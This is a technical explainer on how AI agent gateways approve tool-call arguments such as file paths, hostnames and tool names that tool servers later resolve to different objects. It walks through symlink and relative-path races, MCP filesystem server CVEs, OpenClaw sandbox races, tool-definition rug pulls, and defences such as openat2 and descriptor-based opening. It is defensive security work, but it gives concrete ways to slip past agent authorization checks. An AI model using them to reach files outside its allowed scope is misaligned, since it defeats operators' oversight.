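# Indirect references in AI agent tool calls that are resolved after authorization

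## What does a gateway approve when it approves a tool call?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions such as reading a file, querying a database, fetching a web page or sending a message. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments. A separate program, the tool server, carries out the request. Operators can place another program, a gateway, between the model and the tool server. The gateway allows or refuses each tool call under a policy, such as one that lets the agent read files in only one folder.

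The arguments in a tool call are often references, such as a path that names a file or a hostname that names a machine. The file or machine is the referent, and finding it from the reference is called resolution. A gateway usually approves or denies a call based on the reference, before the tool server resolves it. The server may then reach a different file or machine from the one the policy's author had in mind. The agent can therefore get something nobody meant to allow, even though the gateway followed its rules.

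Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, finds that in many of the disclosed exploits against AI coding agents, a check approved a name and a later step mapped that name to a different object. Operating-system designers have known about this problem for decades. Meanwhile, the number of tools available to agents has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that agents use to discover and call tools offered by servers.

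### From the model's output to the opened file

Take an agent whose user wants a summary of the latest sales report. Before the model can request a file, it needs a tool definition: the tool's name, a description of what it does and a schema of its arguments. Under MCP the client, which is the program that runs the model, fetches these definitions from the tool server and passes them to the model. The model then produces the equivalent of `read_file("reports/latest.csv")`. The client turns this into a message whose form the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page (2026) prescribes. Without its bookkeeping fields, the message looks like this:

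```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "reports/latest.csv" }
  }
}
```

The gateway receives the message first. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference architecture for running agents on server clusters, the gateway sends a policy engine the identity of the agent and the user, the tool, the arguments and some attributes of the session, and the policy engine decides whether to allow the call. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a working gateway in more detail. This gateway checks whether the user's role permits the tool, then compares the arguments with lists of permitted and forbidden patterns, then applies a rate limit. For file tools the patterns are globs, path templates in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters, so a rule such as `reports/*` would match the path in the example. By default,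 aiAuthZ returns a verdict without carrying out the call, so it never opens the file.

Suppose the gateway allows the call. The tool server then asks its operating system to open the path in the message. Because the path is relative, the operating system looks for `reports` in the server's current working directory, then for `latest.csv` inside `reports`. A file with "latest" in its name may well be a symbolic link, a directory entry that holds another path, such as `archive/2026-11.csv`. The operating system normally follows such a link automatically. It then returns a file descriptor, a handle that keeps referring to the opened file even if someone later renames or replaces the entries along the path.

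The gateway therefore approved a string of eighteen characters, while the server opened an object on a disk that the gateway may be unable to read. Policies use names because, as Commey points out, the model emits names and people can read them. An administrator can review the rule `reports/*` at a glance. A rule based on the file system's internal file numbers would mean nothing to that administrator and would go out of date whenever a new report appeared.

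Checking each call is still better than checking once at the start. Surapani and colleagues argue for a decision at every tool call instead of a broad credential issued when the agent starts up. They appeal to complete mediation, the classical principle that a system should check every access at the point of use. A gateway checks every call, but a file's point of use is when it is opened, and the next program does that after the gateway has approved the call.

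### Keeping the text the same

Even before a reference is resolved, the server may execute different text from the text the gateway approved. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* specification (2026), clients copy the tool's name from the message body into an HTTP header so that gateways and load balancers can inspect requests without parsing the body. They copy an argument such as the path only if the tool's definition marks it for copying. A gateway could therefore approve the header while the server executes a body that differs from it. The proposal behind the rule, the Model Context Protocol's *2243 http standardization*, warns of components that rely on "different sources of truth" and requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject a mismatch.

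*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a more general safeguard. A mediator computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the approved call and checks it again just before execution. Both measures keep the wording of the call fixed, but not the file it refers to, because `reports/latest.csv` has the same hash wherever the link leads.

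### When an approval carries over

Let n be the reference, P the policy, and resolve(n, c, t) the referent of n in context c at time t. The context is everything besides the name and the time that affects the result, including the machine and its file system, the working directory, and the DNS resolver that turns hostnames into network addresses. The gateway decides at time 0 and the server acts at time 1.

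- The gateway approves if P holds for resolve(n, context of gateway, time 0).
- The server acts on resolve(n, context of server, time 1).

The approval carries over only if both expressions give the same referent, or if P also holds for the second.

Security requires P to hold for whatever the server touches. If the server opens the same file the gateway checked, the gateway can establish this without observing the opening. A different referent may also be harmless. For example, `latest.csv` may move from the October report to the November report between the check and the opening, which is fine if the policy permits both. Human approvals are often stricter. Commey treats a person's approval as a check like any other, covering an operation on particular objects. If a reviewer looked at one file and allowed one operation on it, P means "this file", and any other referent violates it.

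Many gateways skip the resolution step in the first expression. When aiAuthZ matches a path against a glob, it applies the policy to n itself without resolving it. Whoever wrote the rule assumed that every name beginning with `reports/` leads to something in the reports folder. For such a gateway, the referent in the first expression is the one the rule assumes, and no program has checked whether it is the real one.

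The two expressions share n but differ in time and context, and the function "resolve" may also differ because two separate programs do the work. If time, context and function were all the same, the expressions would be identical and give the same result. A wrong referent therefore always comes from a difference in at least one of the three.

Time is the familiar case: the link `latest.csv` leads to a sales report when the gateway decides and to the payroll file when the server opens it. The interval is the check-to-use gap, and a flaw that depends on it is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, or TOCTOU. In 2003 Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls*, gave a general outline of this race from work on Janus, a sandbox that paused a program's system calls (its requests to the core of the operating system, the kernel) and approved or refused them before the kernel executed them. The outline has three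 steps:

1. Janus grants permission for an operation whose effect depends on state that other processes can change.
2. That state changes, so that the operation would now break the policy.
3. The operating system performs the operation all the same. In Garfinkel's words, "access is granted, but not the access that Janus approved".

A gateway in front of a tool server works the same way. One program checks a request and another executes it, and neither prevents the links, directories or address records that determine what the request refers to from changing.

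*Mind the Gap* (2025) examines a wider gap of the same sort, in which an agent looks something up with one tool call and acts on the answer with a later one, when the answer may be out of date. It proposes fusing such pairs of calls into a single tool. This removes the wait between the calls, but the fused call must still pass from gateway to server, so the gap between those two remains.

Even if nothing changes after approval, a gateway and a tool can resolve the same reference differently because they run in different contexts. On Linux, the path `/proc/self/cwd` stands for the working directory of whichever process uses it, so, as Garfinkel observed, a monitor and the program it monitors can get different directories from the same string. This is normal for a gateway in another container or on another machine, where its own `reports` folder, if it has one, holds different files. Hostnames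 can also resolve differently. A company's internal DNS resolver may return a private address for a name that an outside resolver maps to a public one.

Kodathala runs the gateway on a host for which the agent holds no credentials, and gives a good reason: a permission system inside a compromised process is compromised along with it. But this separation also prevents the gateway from reading any files on the agent's side, so a more careful lookup on the gateway's own machine would not help.

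Differences in rules are the easiest to overlook. The file `.env` often holds passwords, and a policy may forbid it by name. The default macOS file system ignores case, so the path `.ENV` opens the same file. A gateway that compares letters exactly will allow `.ENV`. Commey notes that a rule protecting one spelling must also catch the other.

The repairs that can help depend on the cause. A race requires something to change between authorization and resolution, whether through an attacker or by accident, so shortening that gap makes a race less likely. Shortening it doesn't help if the gateway and server resolve the reference in different contexts or by different rules, because the same call then reaches the same wrong file every time. Even a gateway that runs in the server's directory with an exact copy of its rules is still vulnerable to races.

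### The tool's name is a reference too

So far the example has treated only the path as uncertain. But the name `read_file` also refers to a definition that the server publishes and code that it runs, and both can change. When a user or administrator reads the definition and accepts the tool, P holds for what they read, but later calls use the same name and may reach something different. The Model Context Protocol lets a server's set of tools change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that servers that announce such changes notify subscribed clients. A harmful change after approval, known as a rug pull, fits the same two expressions, with time 0 at the approval and time 1 at any later call. The gap between them may last for months.

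The protocol calls for unique tool names only within a single server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and a proxy that merges their lists has to keep them apart. A server's tool list may also vary with a request's credentials, so an administrator who reviews the tools under one account may not see the list that the agent gets under another.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveys 39 papers and traces both races over files or web pages and attacks through MCP tool definitions to authorization that the system checks once and never rechecks. Papers on one subject do not cite papers on the other, although revalidating immediately before use might defend against both. The argument is structural, and Rashidi ran no experiment to test whether a defence against one also works against the other.

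In the file example, the tool server may be honest while someone else moves the link, but a server that publishes a tool definition may make the harmful change itself. Having that server check again would then achieve little, which could limit how far the file example applies to tool definitions. However, the definition reaches the client as text, which a gateway on the route can inspect. The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* records a hash of each tool's metadata at approval and rejects or quarantines a server whose metadata changes. This is called pinning, which means recording the exact referent or content that someone approved and refusing any other. The hash covers the published metadata but not the code behind it.

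### Which arguments are references

Some arguments don't raise the problem. The body of an e-mail, for example, is content that a server can use as it stands. Ameur and colleagues single out arguments that determine whom or what a call reaches, such as a recipient, an endpoint or a path. Each of the references that matter most here is resolved by its own mechanism, so each has its own ways of resolving to something other than what the gateway approved.

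| Reference | Referent | How the two can separate |
|---|---|---|
| File path | The file that the operating system opens | Someone changes a symbolic link, or moves the directory from which a relative path starts |
| Hostname | The machine at the network address that DNS returns | A later lookup returns another address, as in DNS rebinding |
| URL | The resource that the server finally fetches | A redirect leads elsewhere, or two programs parse the URL differently |
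| Tool name | The definition and behaviour behind the name | The server changes either one after approval |

Handles are similar to these but simpler. A server that must remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can issue an identifier like `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For servers that authenticate their callers, the Model Context Protocol describes this handle as "a name, not a capability", so holding it should not give a caller any right to the basket. The protocol also recommends opaque identifiers, because those with a visible structure are easier to guess. A gateway can't check an opaque identifier by pattern matching, so the protocol advises the server, which can look up the basket, to check the caller's authorization on every call.

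## How can an approved file path open a different file?

The operating system resolves a path one component at a time, and it starts over each time a program uses the path. In the earlier example, the tool server's kernel looked up `reports` in the working directory, say `/srv/agent`, then looked up `latest.csv` in `reports` and found a symbolic link (symlink) containing the text `archive/2026-11.csv`. On Linux and macOS, the kernel resolves that text starting from `reports`, the directory that contains the link. If the text began with a slash, the kernel would start from the root of the file system instead, as it does for any path that begins with a slash (an absolute path).

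Any directory in the path may also be a symlink. If `reports` were a link to `/mnt/finance`, every path beginning with `reports/` would lead into the finance folder. A check that examined only the last component of the path would not detect the link, because that component is an ordinary file.

In a path, `..` means the parent of the directory the kernel has reached, which may not be the directory the text suggests. Suppose `reports/old` is a symlink to `/mnt/backup/2024`. A program that simplifies `reports/old/../notes.txt` as text removes `old/..` and gets `reports/notes.txt`. The kernel follows the link first and opens `/mnt/backup/notes.txt`. The official Python toolkit for MCP servers includes a text check that counts components to see whether `..` would lead above the starting point, and it would accept this path. The toolkit documentation, Model Context Protocol's *path_security*,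 describes the check as string-level and directs developers to a different function for real file access.

Hard links and mount points are harder to detect because they don't show in the path. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file. For example, `reports/summary.csv` and `payroll/salaries.csv` can be two names for one file. The filesystem treats both names equally, so resolving every symlink in the first path still gives a path inside `reports`. The server can read the file's link count, which shows whether other names exist but not where they are.

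A mount point is a directory at which the kernel has attached another file system or, on Linux, another directory. After something is mounted over `reports`, the same paths beneath it lead to different files. Mounting normally requires administrator rights, but container software does it routinely, so `/workspace` can lead to different files in two containers on one machine.

### Races over links and directories

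Other programs can change links and directories at any moment, so a path may later resolve to a different file. In Garfinkel's example, a Janus sandbox policy lets a program write to `/tmp/foo` and `/tmp/bar` but only read `/tmp/baz`. At the start, `/tmp/foo` is a symlink to `/tmp/bar`.

1. A process asks to open `/tmp/foo` for reading and writing.
2. Janus follows the link, finds that the policy permits both `/tmp/foo` and `/tmp/bar`, and approves.
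3. Another process deletes the link and creates a new one with the same name, pointing to `/tmp/baz`.
4. The operating system opens `/tmp/foo`, follows the new link and gives the first process write access to `/tmp/baz`.

Janus performed its check correctly. It resolved the link, which many gateways never do, and checked both names. The other process may even have requested its change before the check, because the change only has to take effect afterward.

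A similar race can happen without a symlink. Suppose a process is working in `/tmp/foo/bar` and may use only files under `/tmp`. It asks for `../../etc/shadow`. Janus resolves this to `/tmp/etc/shadow`, because `/tmp` is two levels above the working directory, and approves the request. Before the file is opened, another process renames `/tmp/foo/bar` to `/tmp/bar`. The first process is still in the same directory, but that directory is now only two levels below the root, so the same path opens `/etc/shadow`, where Unix systems keep password hashes. Garfinkel called this a relative-path race and observed in 2003 that it had been studied much less than the symlink race, although it did not seem to be specific to sandboxes.

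Threads, which run in parallel inside one process, can cause the same problem because on Linux they may share a working directory. In Garfinkel's example, Janus approves one thread's request for `shadow` while the working directory is `/tmp`. A second thread then switches the directory to `/etc`, so the approved request opens `/etc/shadow` even though no file or link has changed. A tool server that handles several calls in one process and changes directory for some of them could open the wrong file this way without an attacker.

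### Why the canonical path is still only a name

A common fix is to convert the path to canonical form before checking it. The canonical path is absolute and contains no `.`, `..` or symlinks. In the opening example, it is `/srv/agent/reports/archive/2026-11.csv`. This lets a policy treat `../foo` and `/tmp/foo` as the same file when they are.

It is easy to make mistakes when converting paths. For example, a process can have its own root directory, which changes what every absolute path refers to. Janus's developers first wrote their own conversion code, which was wrong because they overlooked a few such cases. They then had the kernel do the conversion in the context of the monitored process, which also made the policy engine several hundred lines shorter.

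Even a correct canonical path doesn't prevent the race. If `/tmp/foo` resolves to `/tmp/bar`, another process can still replace `/tmp/bar` with a symlink to `/tmp/baz` before the file is opened. With sufficient permissions, it can replace `/tmp` with a link to `/etc`. Passing the canonical path to the server instead of the original doesn't help, because the kernel still resolves the canonical path from the root.

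In the notation of the previous section, canonicalization turns the reference n into a new reference n′. The server then acts on resolve(n′, context of server, time 1). This is the file that the gateway checked if nothing has changed and the contexts match, but it may be any file if a directory or link along n′ has changed.

Forbidding symlinks seems simpler, and Garfinkel worked through three ways of doing it:

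- Stop the program from creating links to files it may not freely use. Unsafe links may already exist, and other processes can create more.
- Stop the program from creating or renaming any link. It can still rename the directory that contains a relative link, which may change where the link leads.
- Refuse any path that ends in a link, and have the kernel reject a link that appears at the last moment. The kernel option for this covers only the final component, so `tmp` in `/tmp/foo` could still be a link.

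Garfinkel concluded that merely restricting which operations a program may perform did not seem to solve the problem in general. Opening a file safely relies on file descriptors instead of names.

The MCP toolkit recommends the function `safe_join` for file access. It adds the requested path to a permitted base directory, resolves the result through the operating system and rejects anything outside the base. The Model Context Protocol documentation calls this the "gold-standard" check but describes its protection against symlinks as "point-in-time". The function returns a path that the caller opens later, and someone may replace a directory with a symlink before then. The documentation therefore advises further protection at the moment of opening if other programs may be changing the same folders.

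### Flaws that need no timing

In many path flaws, the check wrongly approves a path even though nothing changes between the check and the opening of the file, so the same call succeeds every time. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, describes two such flaws in Anthropic's filesystem server, one of the reference implementations of MCP. The server is meant to let an agent read and write files only inside directories that the user lists when starting it.

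The flaw listed as CVE-2025-53110 in the public catalogue of software flaws arose because the server checked whether the text of a requested path started with the path of an allowed directory. If the user allowed `/srv/reports`, then `/srv/reports/may.csv` passed. `/srv/reports_private/pay.csv` also passed because it starts with the same twelve characters, even though `reports_private` is a separate folder. Comparing whole path components, or requiring a slash after the directory's name, would have rejected the second path.

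The other flaw, CVE-2025-53109, concerned symlinks, and here the server did resolve the path before deciding. Its validation function worked in three steps:

1. Compare the text of the path with the allowed directories.
2. Resolve all symlinks and compare the resulting real path with the allowed directories. If it lies outside them, raise an error.
3. If step 2 raises an error, check the parent directory of the original path. If the parent is allowed, approve the original path.

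The third step was meant to let agents create files, since a file that does not exist yet has no real path to check. But the error handler treated a refusal in step 2 the same way as a missing file. Suppose a link inside `/srv/reports` led to a system file. Step 2 found the real path and correctly refused it. Step 3 caught the refusal, found that the link itself was in an allowed folder, and approved the call. The server then opened the original path and followed the link to the system file.

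With that link in place, an agent could read or change any file that the account running the server could access. Beber also showed that writing to a file that macOS acts on at login could make the computer run a program the attacker chose. Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the fix on 1 July.

Both flaws score 7.3 out of 10, or "high", on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scores appear in *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) from OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. Among the older version numbers, INCIBE and OSV list 0.6.4 as fixed, whereas Beber and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describe versions before 0.6.3 as vulnerable. All of them list 2025.7.1 as fixed, so that is the safer minimum.

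The server now checks the real path of every entry, even when it processes a folder recursively, according to a September 2026 post on a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2026). The same post reports that the server is downloaded about 2.8 million times a month.

Glama's *write_file*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the server's code for writing files. After validating the path, the server tries to create the file in a way that fails if anything with that name exists, including a symlink. If something does exist, the server writes the content to a randomly named temporary file in the same folder, then renames that file over the old entry. Renaming replaces a symlink instead of following it, so a symlink planted as the last component of the path no longer diverts the write.

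However, both operations still take the path as a string. If someone replaced a directory higher in the path with a symlink after validation, the kernel would follow that link in either case. The repair removes the two flaws that Beber found, but the code that Glama shows removes only part of the race.

Other MCP file servers have made similar mistakes. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67364* (2026) covers fast-filesystem-mcp, whose version 3.4.0 validated paths with a function that tidied the text but did not follow symlinks, so a link inside an allowed folder could lead to a forbidden one. The post at Openwall reports a symlink escape in another agent tool. Its author judged that the problem was not systemic because the reference server and two other file servers did check for links. This small sample suggests that the defence against fixed links is well known but that some developers still leave it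 out.

### Two races in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source platform, launched in late 2025, that connects language models to files, commands and online services. Operators can run an agent's commands in sandboxes managed by separate software called OpenShell. In 2026 the security company Cyera found two race conditions in OpenClaw's file bridge, the component that carries out file operations for those sandboxes.

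Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* gives the same explanation for both. The bridge confirmed that a path was inside the mount root, the top directory assigned to the sandbox, then read or wrote the file in a separate step. Anyone who could replace the approved path with a symlink between those steps could redirect the operation outside the mount root. As in Garfinkel's `/tmp/foo` example, the result of the check was correct when the check ran but outdated by the time the file was opened.

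CVE-2026-44112 affected writes, so an attacker could use it to overwrite configuration files on the host or plant a script that would keep running there. CVE-2026-44113 affected reads and could expose passwords, keys and other files that the sandbox was supposed to protect.

Cyera reported the flaws on 22 April 2026, and OpenClaw's maintainers merged the fixes the next day. The GitHub advisories, which OSV reproduces as *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) for writes and *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) for reads, list versions up to 2026.4.21 as vulnerable and 2026.4.22 as fixed. For reads, the repaired bridge opens the file before checking its descriptor and rejects unsafe hard links.

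The published severity scores differ widely. VulnCheck, a company authorized to issue CVE records, issued the official ones. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) and *CVE-2026-44113* (2026) preserve them as of 6 May. VulnCheck raised the scores a week later, as its own *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) and *CVE-2026-44113* (2026) show.

| Rating | Writes (CVE-2026-44112) | Reads (CVE-2026-44113) |
|---|---|---|
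| GitHub advisory, CVSS 3.1 | 5.3 | No score |
| GitHub advisory, CVSS 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| CVE record on 6 May, CVSS 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| CVE record on 13 May, CVSS 3.1 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| CVE record on 13 May, CVSS 4.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Someone looking up the write flaw may therefore find it rated medium, high or critical. Ratings differ even within a single database. OSV rates the write flaw 6.0 (medium) under its GitHub identifier but 8.4 (high) in *CVE-2026-44112* (2026). It rates the read flaw 6.8 under its GitHub identifier and 8.3 in *CVE-2026-44113* (2026). Cyera's announcement, *Claw Chain* (2026), gives the version 3.1 scores, which are 9.6 for the write flaw and 7.7 for the read flaw.

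GitHub's advisory scores the write vulnerability at 5.3, rating the attack as complex, with effects confined to the vulnerable component and no effect on the host's availability. VulnCheck scores it at 9.6, rating the attack as simple, with effects beyond the component and a serious effect on availability. Changing only the complexity in VulnCheck's rating to "high" gives 8.2 under the CVSS 3.1 formula, so about two-thirds of the gap comes from the ratings of a successful attack's consequences and the rest from the ratings of its difficulty.

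VulnCheck's rating is more convincing on consequences, because a write that leaves a sandbox reaches the host, and overwriting the host's files can stop it from working. GitHub's rating fits the difficulty of the attack better. CVSS 4.0 lists a race that the attacker must win as an example of a special attack requirement, but VulnCheck's revised rating includes no such requirement. The same record includes a 7 May assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which found no exploitation and judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack.

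Cyera also cites internet scans that found between about 65,000 and 180,000 publicly accessible OpenClaw installations in May 2026. Those counts include installations that never used the optional OpenShell plugin, so they do not measure how many people these two races put at risk.

### When the gateway runs on another machine

Janus, the MCP file server and the OpenClaw bridge could all inspect the file system they were protecting, but a gateway on another machine may receive only the path string. With only the string, it can reject absolute paths and `..`, and compare the text with a pattern. If `reports/latest.csv` is a symlink on the tool server's disk, those checks cannot detect the link or determine where it leads.

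Looking the path up on the gateway's own disk can be worse than not looking, because it may find a convincing but irrelevant file. OpenClaw's current documentation, OpenClaw's *OpenShell*, shows how two copies of a folder can drift apart. An OpenShell sandbox may run on the same host as the agent or on separate infrastructure, and the operator chooses which copy of the agent's files is authoritative:

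- In "mirror" mode, the default, the host's copy is authoritative. OpenClaw copies it into the sandbox before each command and copies the results back afterwards.
- In "remote" mode, OpenClaw copies the host's files into the sandbox once. After that the file tools work directly on the sandbox's copy, and OpenClaw sends no changes in either direction.

In remote mode, a gateway that inspected the host's files would be checking an old copy. It might find an ordinary report from the day the sandbox started, while the agent's call opened a symlink that a command had since created inside the sandbox.

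Mirror mode keeps the copies closer together, but it never copies symlinks in either direction. This prevents a command in the sandbox from creating a link on the host through synchronization, but it also means that the same path can lead to different kinds of object on the two sides. If `latest.csv` is a symlink on the host and a command creates an ordinary file with that name in the sandbox, OpenClaw keeps the host's link and ignores the new file when it copies the results back.

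In mirror mode, OpenClaw's bridge now resolves the path again on the host before every read, write, deletion or renaming, and it rejects symlinks in the middle of a path. For files on the remote side, according to the documentation, the sandbox's system image must include Python so that pinned reads and changes can run there. OpenClaw also checks a command's working directory in two steps. It inspects the host's directories beforehand, but checks the remote machine's permissions only when the command starts.

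Garfinkel's advice to resolve a path in the context of the process that will use it is harder to follow when that process runs on another machine. The gateway could request the canonical path from the tool server before deciding, which would reveal an existing link. But the gateway would have to trust the reply, and the server would resolve the returned path again when the approved call arrived. The extra network exchange would also give someone more time to change the link.

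## How can a file tool open only the file that was approved?

A file tool can open the file, check the opened file, and then read or write through the same file descriptor. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues (2008) explain in *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution* that the binding between a descriptor and its file never changes, so later changes to the path cannot redirect the tool.

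Many programs check the path first and open it afterwards. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, shows this mistake in the programming language Go. For the sales report, it looks like this in pseudocode:

```
path = resolve_links("/srv/agent/reports/latest.csv")
if path is not inside "/srv/agent/reports": refuse
file = open(path)                  # the kernel looks up the whole path again
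return read(file)
```

A link can change between the two lookups. The safer order needs only one:

```
reports = open_directory("/srv/agent/reports")   # once, when the server starts
file = open_inside(reports, "latest.csv")        # fails if the path leads outside
if file is not a regular file: close it and refuse
return read(file)                                # same descriptor, no new lookup
```

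The hard part is `open_inside`. The tool can learn the file's type, owner, link count and inode number (the file system's internal number for the file) from a descriptor, but none of these shows which folder the file is in. Some systems can also report a path for an open file, but a file with several hard links has several paths. Keeping the lookup itself inside the folder is more dependable.

That is enough when the policy permits everything in the folder. If a person approved only one report, `latest.csv` could still point to a different report in `reports` by the time the tool opens it. To prevent this, the program that shows the file to the reviewer can keep it open until the agent uses it. Or it can record the file's device and inode numbers, and the tool can compare them with those of the file it opens. Keeping the file open is safer, because a file system may give a deleted file's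 inode number to a new file.

### Why checking the path more often does not help

It is tempting to keep the wrong order and simply check more often. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that this cannot work reliably. They studied Unix programs that run with an administrator's privileges on behalf of an ordinary user. Such a program could call `access` to ask whether the user may read a path, then call `open` on the same path. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

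- The program can check the user's rights only through the path, not through a descriptor.
- No system call both checks the rights and returns a descriptor or another fixed identifier for the file.
- The attacker can win every race against the program.

In the proof, the attacker puts a permitted file in place just before each check and a forbidden file in place just after it, however many checks the program makes. The program then accesses the permitted file in every check and the forbidden one in all its other operations, so it never sees an inconsistency. Dean and Hu note that the argument applies to any resource that a program cannot check and acquire in a single step.

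They then weakened the third assumption. Their program checks and opens the path once, then repeats both steps k more times, each time comparing the newly opened file with the earlier one. An attacker needs the permitted file in place for all k + 1 checks and the same forbidden file in place for all k + 1 openings. The attacker must therefore win 2k + 1 races, swapping the files between every two consecutive steps. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability about p^(2k+1). For p = 0.1 and k = 7, this is 0.1^15, or one in a million billion.

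In Dean and Hu's tests without extra rounds, the attack succeeded once in 1.5 million attempts on a single-processor Linux machine, but 117,573 times in a million on a machine with two processors. Most computers now have several processor cores, so the second result is more relevant today. When Dean and Hu added pauses to make the races easy to win, the attacker succeeded on Linux in 99,992 of 100,000 attempts with no extra rounds, 43,479 with one and 550 with five.

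In 2005, about a year after Dean and Hu proposed the defence, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues broke both the original scheme and a more heavily randomized variant. Their reply reused Dean and Hu's main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. An attacker who chose the path could slow each lookup and observe when it began, which raised p almost to 1. The extra rounds then add little protection, because even at p = 0.99 an attacker wins fifteen races in a row 86% of the time. Hu later conceded, in a note that Tsafrir and colleagues quote, that the attack had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme.

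### Following the path one component at a time

Tsafrir and colleagues observed that an attacker who controlled the path could control the timing, because a system call takes longer on a longer path. So they had the program split the path and resolve one component at a time. One version kept Dean and Hu's repeated checks but applied them to each component. They estimated that even a perfectly synchronized attacker would need tens to millions of years to defeat nine rounds. A year later, Cai, Gui and Johnson defeated this version in *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2009) by making the lookup of even a single component slow.

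The other version of the algorithm is deterministic. For each component of the path, the program inspects the directory entry without following a link, opens it, and confirms that the opened object is the one it inspected. It then checks the object's recorded permissions against the user's identity. Dean and Hu's theorem does not cover this method, because the program checks the objects along the path itself instead of having the kernel check the whole path.

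For a path of six components, the method took 3.3 to 5.8 times as long as the insecure pair of calls. On the fastest test machine, it took about 25 microseconds instead of 4, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to write a tool call.

The 2008 program moved from one directory to the next by changing its working directory, which can misdirect other threads in the same process, as in Garfinkel's example. The system call `openat` avoids this by opening a name relative to a directory descriptor. But `openat` alone does not confine access to that directory, because it accepts absolute paths and lets `..` and symlinks lead out, according to the Go project's proposal for a safer interface.

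The kernel flag `O_NOFOLLOW` rejects a symlink only in the last component of a path. If the tool uses this flag to open one component at a time, each component is the last in the path being opened, so the flag covers all of them.

Starting from a descriptor for `reports`, the walk to the sales report has four steps:

1. The tool tries to open `latest.csv` relative to `reports` with `O_NOFOLLOW`. The attempt fails because `latest.csv` is a symlink.
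2. The tool reads the text of the link, `archive/2026-11.csv`, through the same directory descriptor. It would refuse an absolute path here.
3. It opens `archive` relative to `reports`, again with `O_NOFOLLOW`, and keeps the new descriptor.
4. It opens `2026-11.csv` relative to `archive` in the same way, then checks the file it has opened.

If someone changes the link between steps 1 and 2, the tool reads the new text and applies the same rules to it. If someone replaces `archive` with a symlink before step 3, the open fails. The tool must also handle `..` itself, either by refusing it or by returning to a parent descriptor it has kept. Asking the kernel for the parent would be unsafe because someone may have moved the current directory.

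Dean told Tsafrir and colleagues that their plan would be "frighteningly difficult to get right". Their core algorithm took only about 50 lines, since the kernel still handles caches, mounts and locking. But a single omission can reintroduce the race. An issue report in the Go project describes how the standard function for deleting a directory tree could follow a symlink that someone had swapped in after the check. On Unix, this happened because the function did not pass `O_NOFOLLOW`.

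### Letting the Linux kernel confine the path

Since version 5.6, Linux has been able to check and open a whole path in one system call. The manual page *openat2(2)* describes a call that takes a directory descriptor, a path and a set of flags that restrict how every component of the path is resolved. If the path breaks one of these restrictions, the call returns an error instead of a file descriptor.

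| Flag | What the kernel refuses | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Absolute paths, absolute symlinks, and any `..` or link that leads out of the starting directory | Relative symlinks that stay inside, hard links, mounts |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Any escape from the starting directory, which the kernel treats as the root | Absolute and relative symlinks, which the kernel resolves inside the directory, as well as hard links and mounts |
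| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | A symlink in any component | Absolute paths, `..`, hard links, mounts |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Crossing a mount point | Anything on the same mount, including files outside the starting directory |

With `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and a descriptor for `reports`, the kernel follows `latest.csv` to `archive/2026-11.csv`. It would refuse the link if the link's target were written as `/srv/agent/reports/archive/2026-11.csv`, even though both paths lead to the same file. With `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, the kernel would look for a folder named `srv` inside `reports`. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` suits a directory that holds a container's entire file system, where absolute links are supposed to start from the container's root.

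`RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` blocks symlinks but does not by itself keep a path inside one folder. The path `../payroll/salaries.csv` may contain no symlinks, yet it leads outside the folder. A tool that must refuse symlinks and stay in one folder needs this flag together with `RESOLVE_BENEATH`.

Linux also has "magic links", entries mostly under `/proc` that behave like symlinks but can lead directly to an object outside a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` currently block them. The manual warns that this may change and advises programs to add `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` explicitly.

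The kernel also handles the relative-path race from the previous section. If another program moves a directory while the kernel is processing `..`, the kernel may be unable to confirm that the path stayed inside. With either confining flag, it then returns an error, and the tool can retry. The tool should limit these retries and refuse the request when they run out, because falling back to an ordinary `open` would restore the race.

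### Other systems and languages

FreeBSD originally had an `O_BENEATH` flag, but *openat2(2)* reports that a bug made it effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which now works like the Linux flag. The macOS manual page *OPEN(2)* lists a flag with the same name, along with `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY`, which refuses symlinks anywhere in the path. On Windows, a program can pass a handle to a starting directory to the system function `NtCreateFile`. The Go proposal treats this as the equivalent of `openat`.

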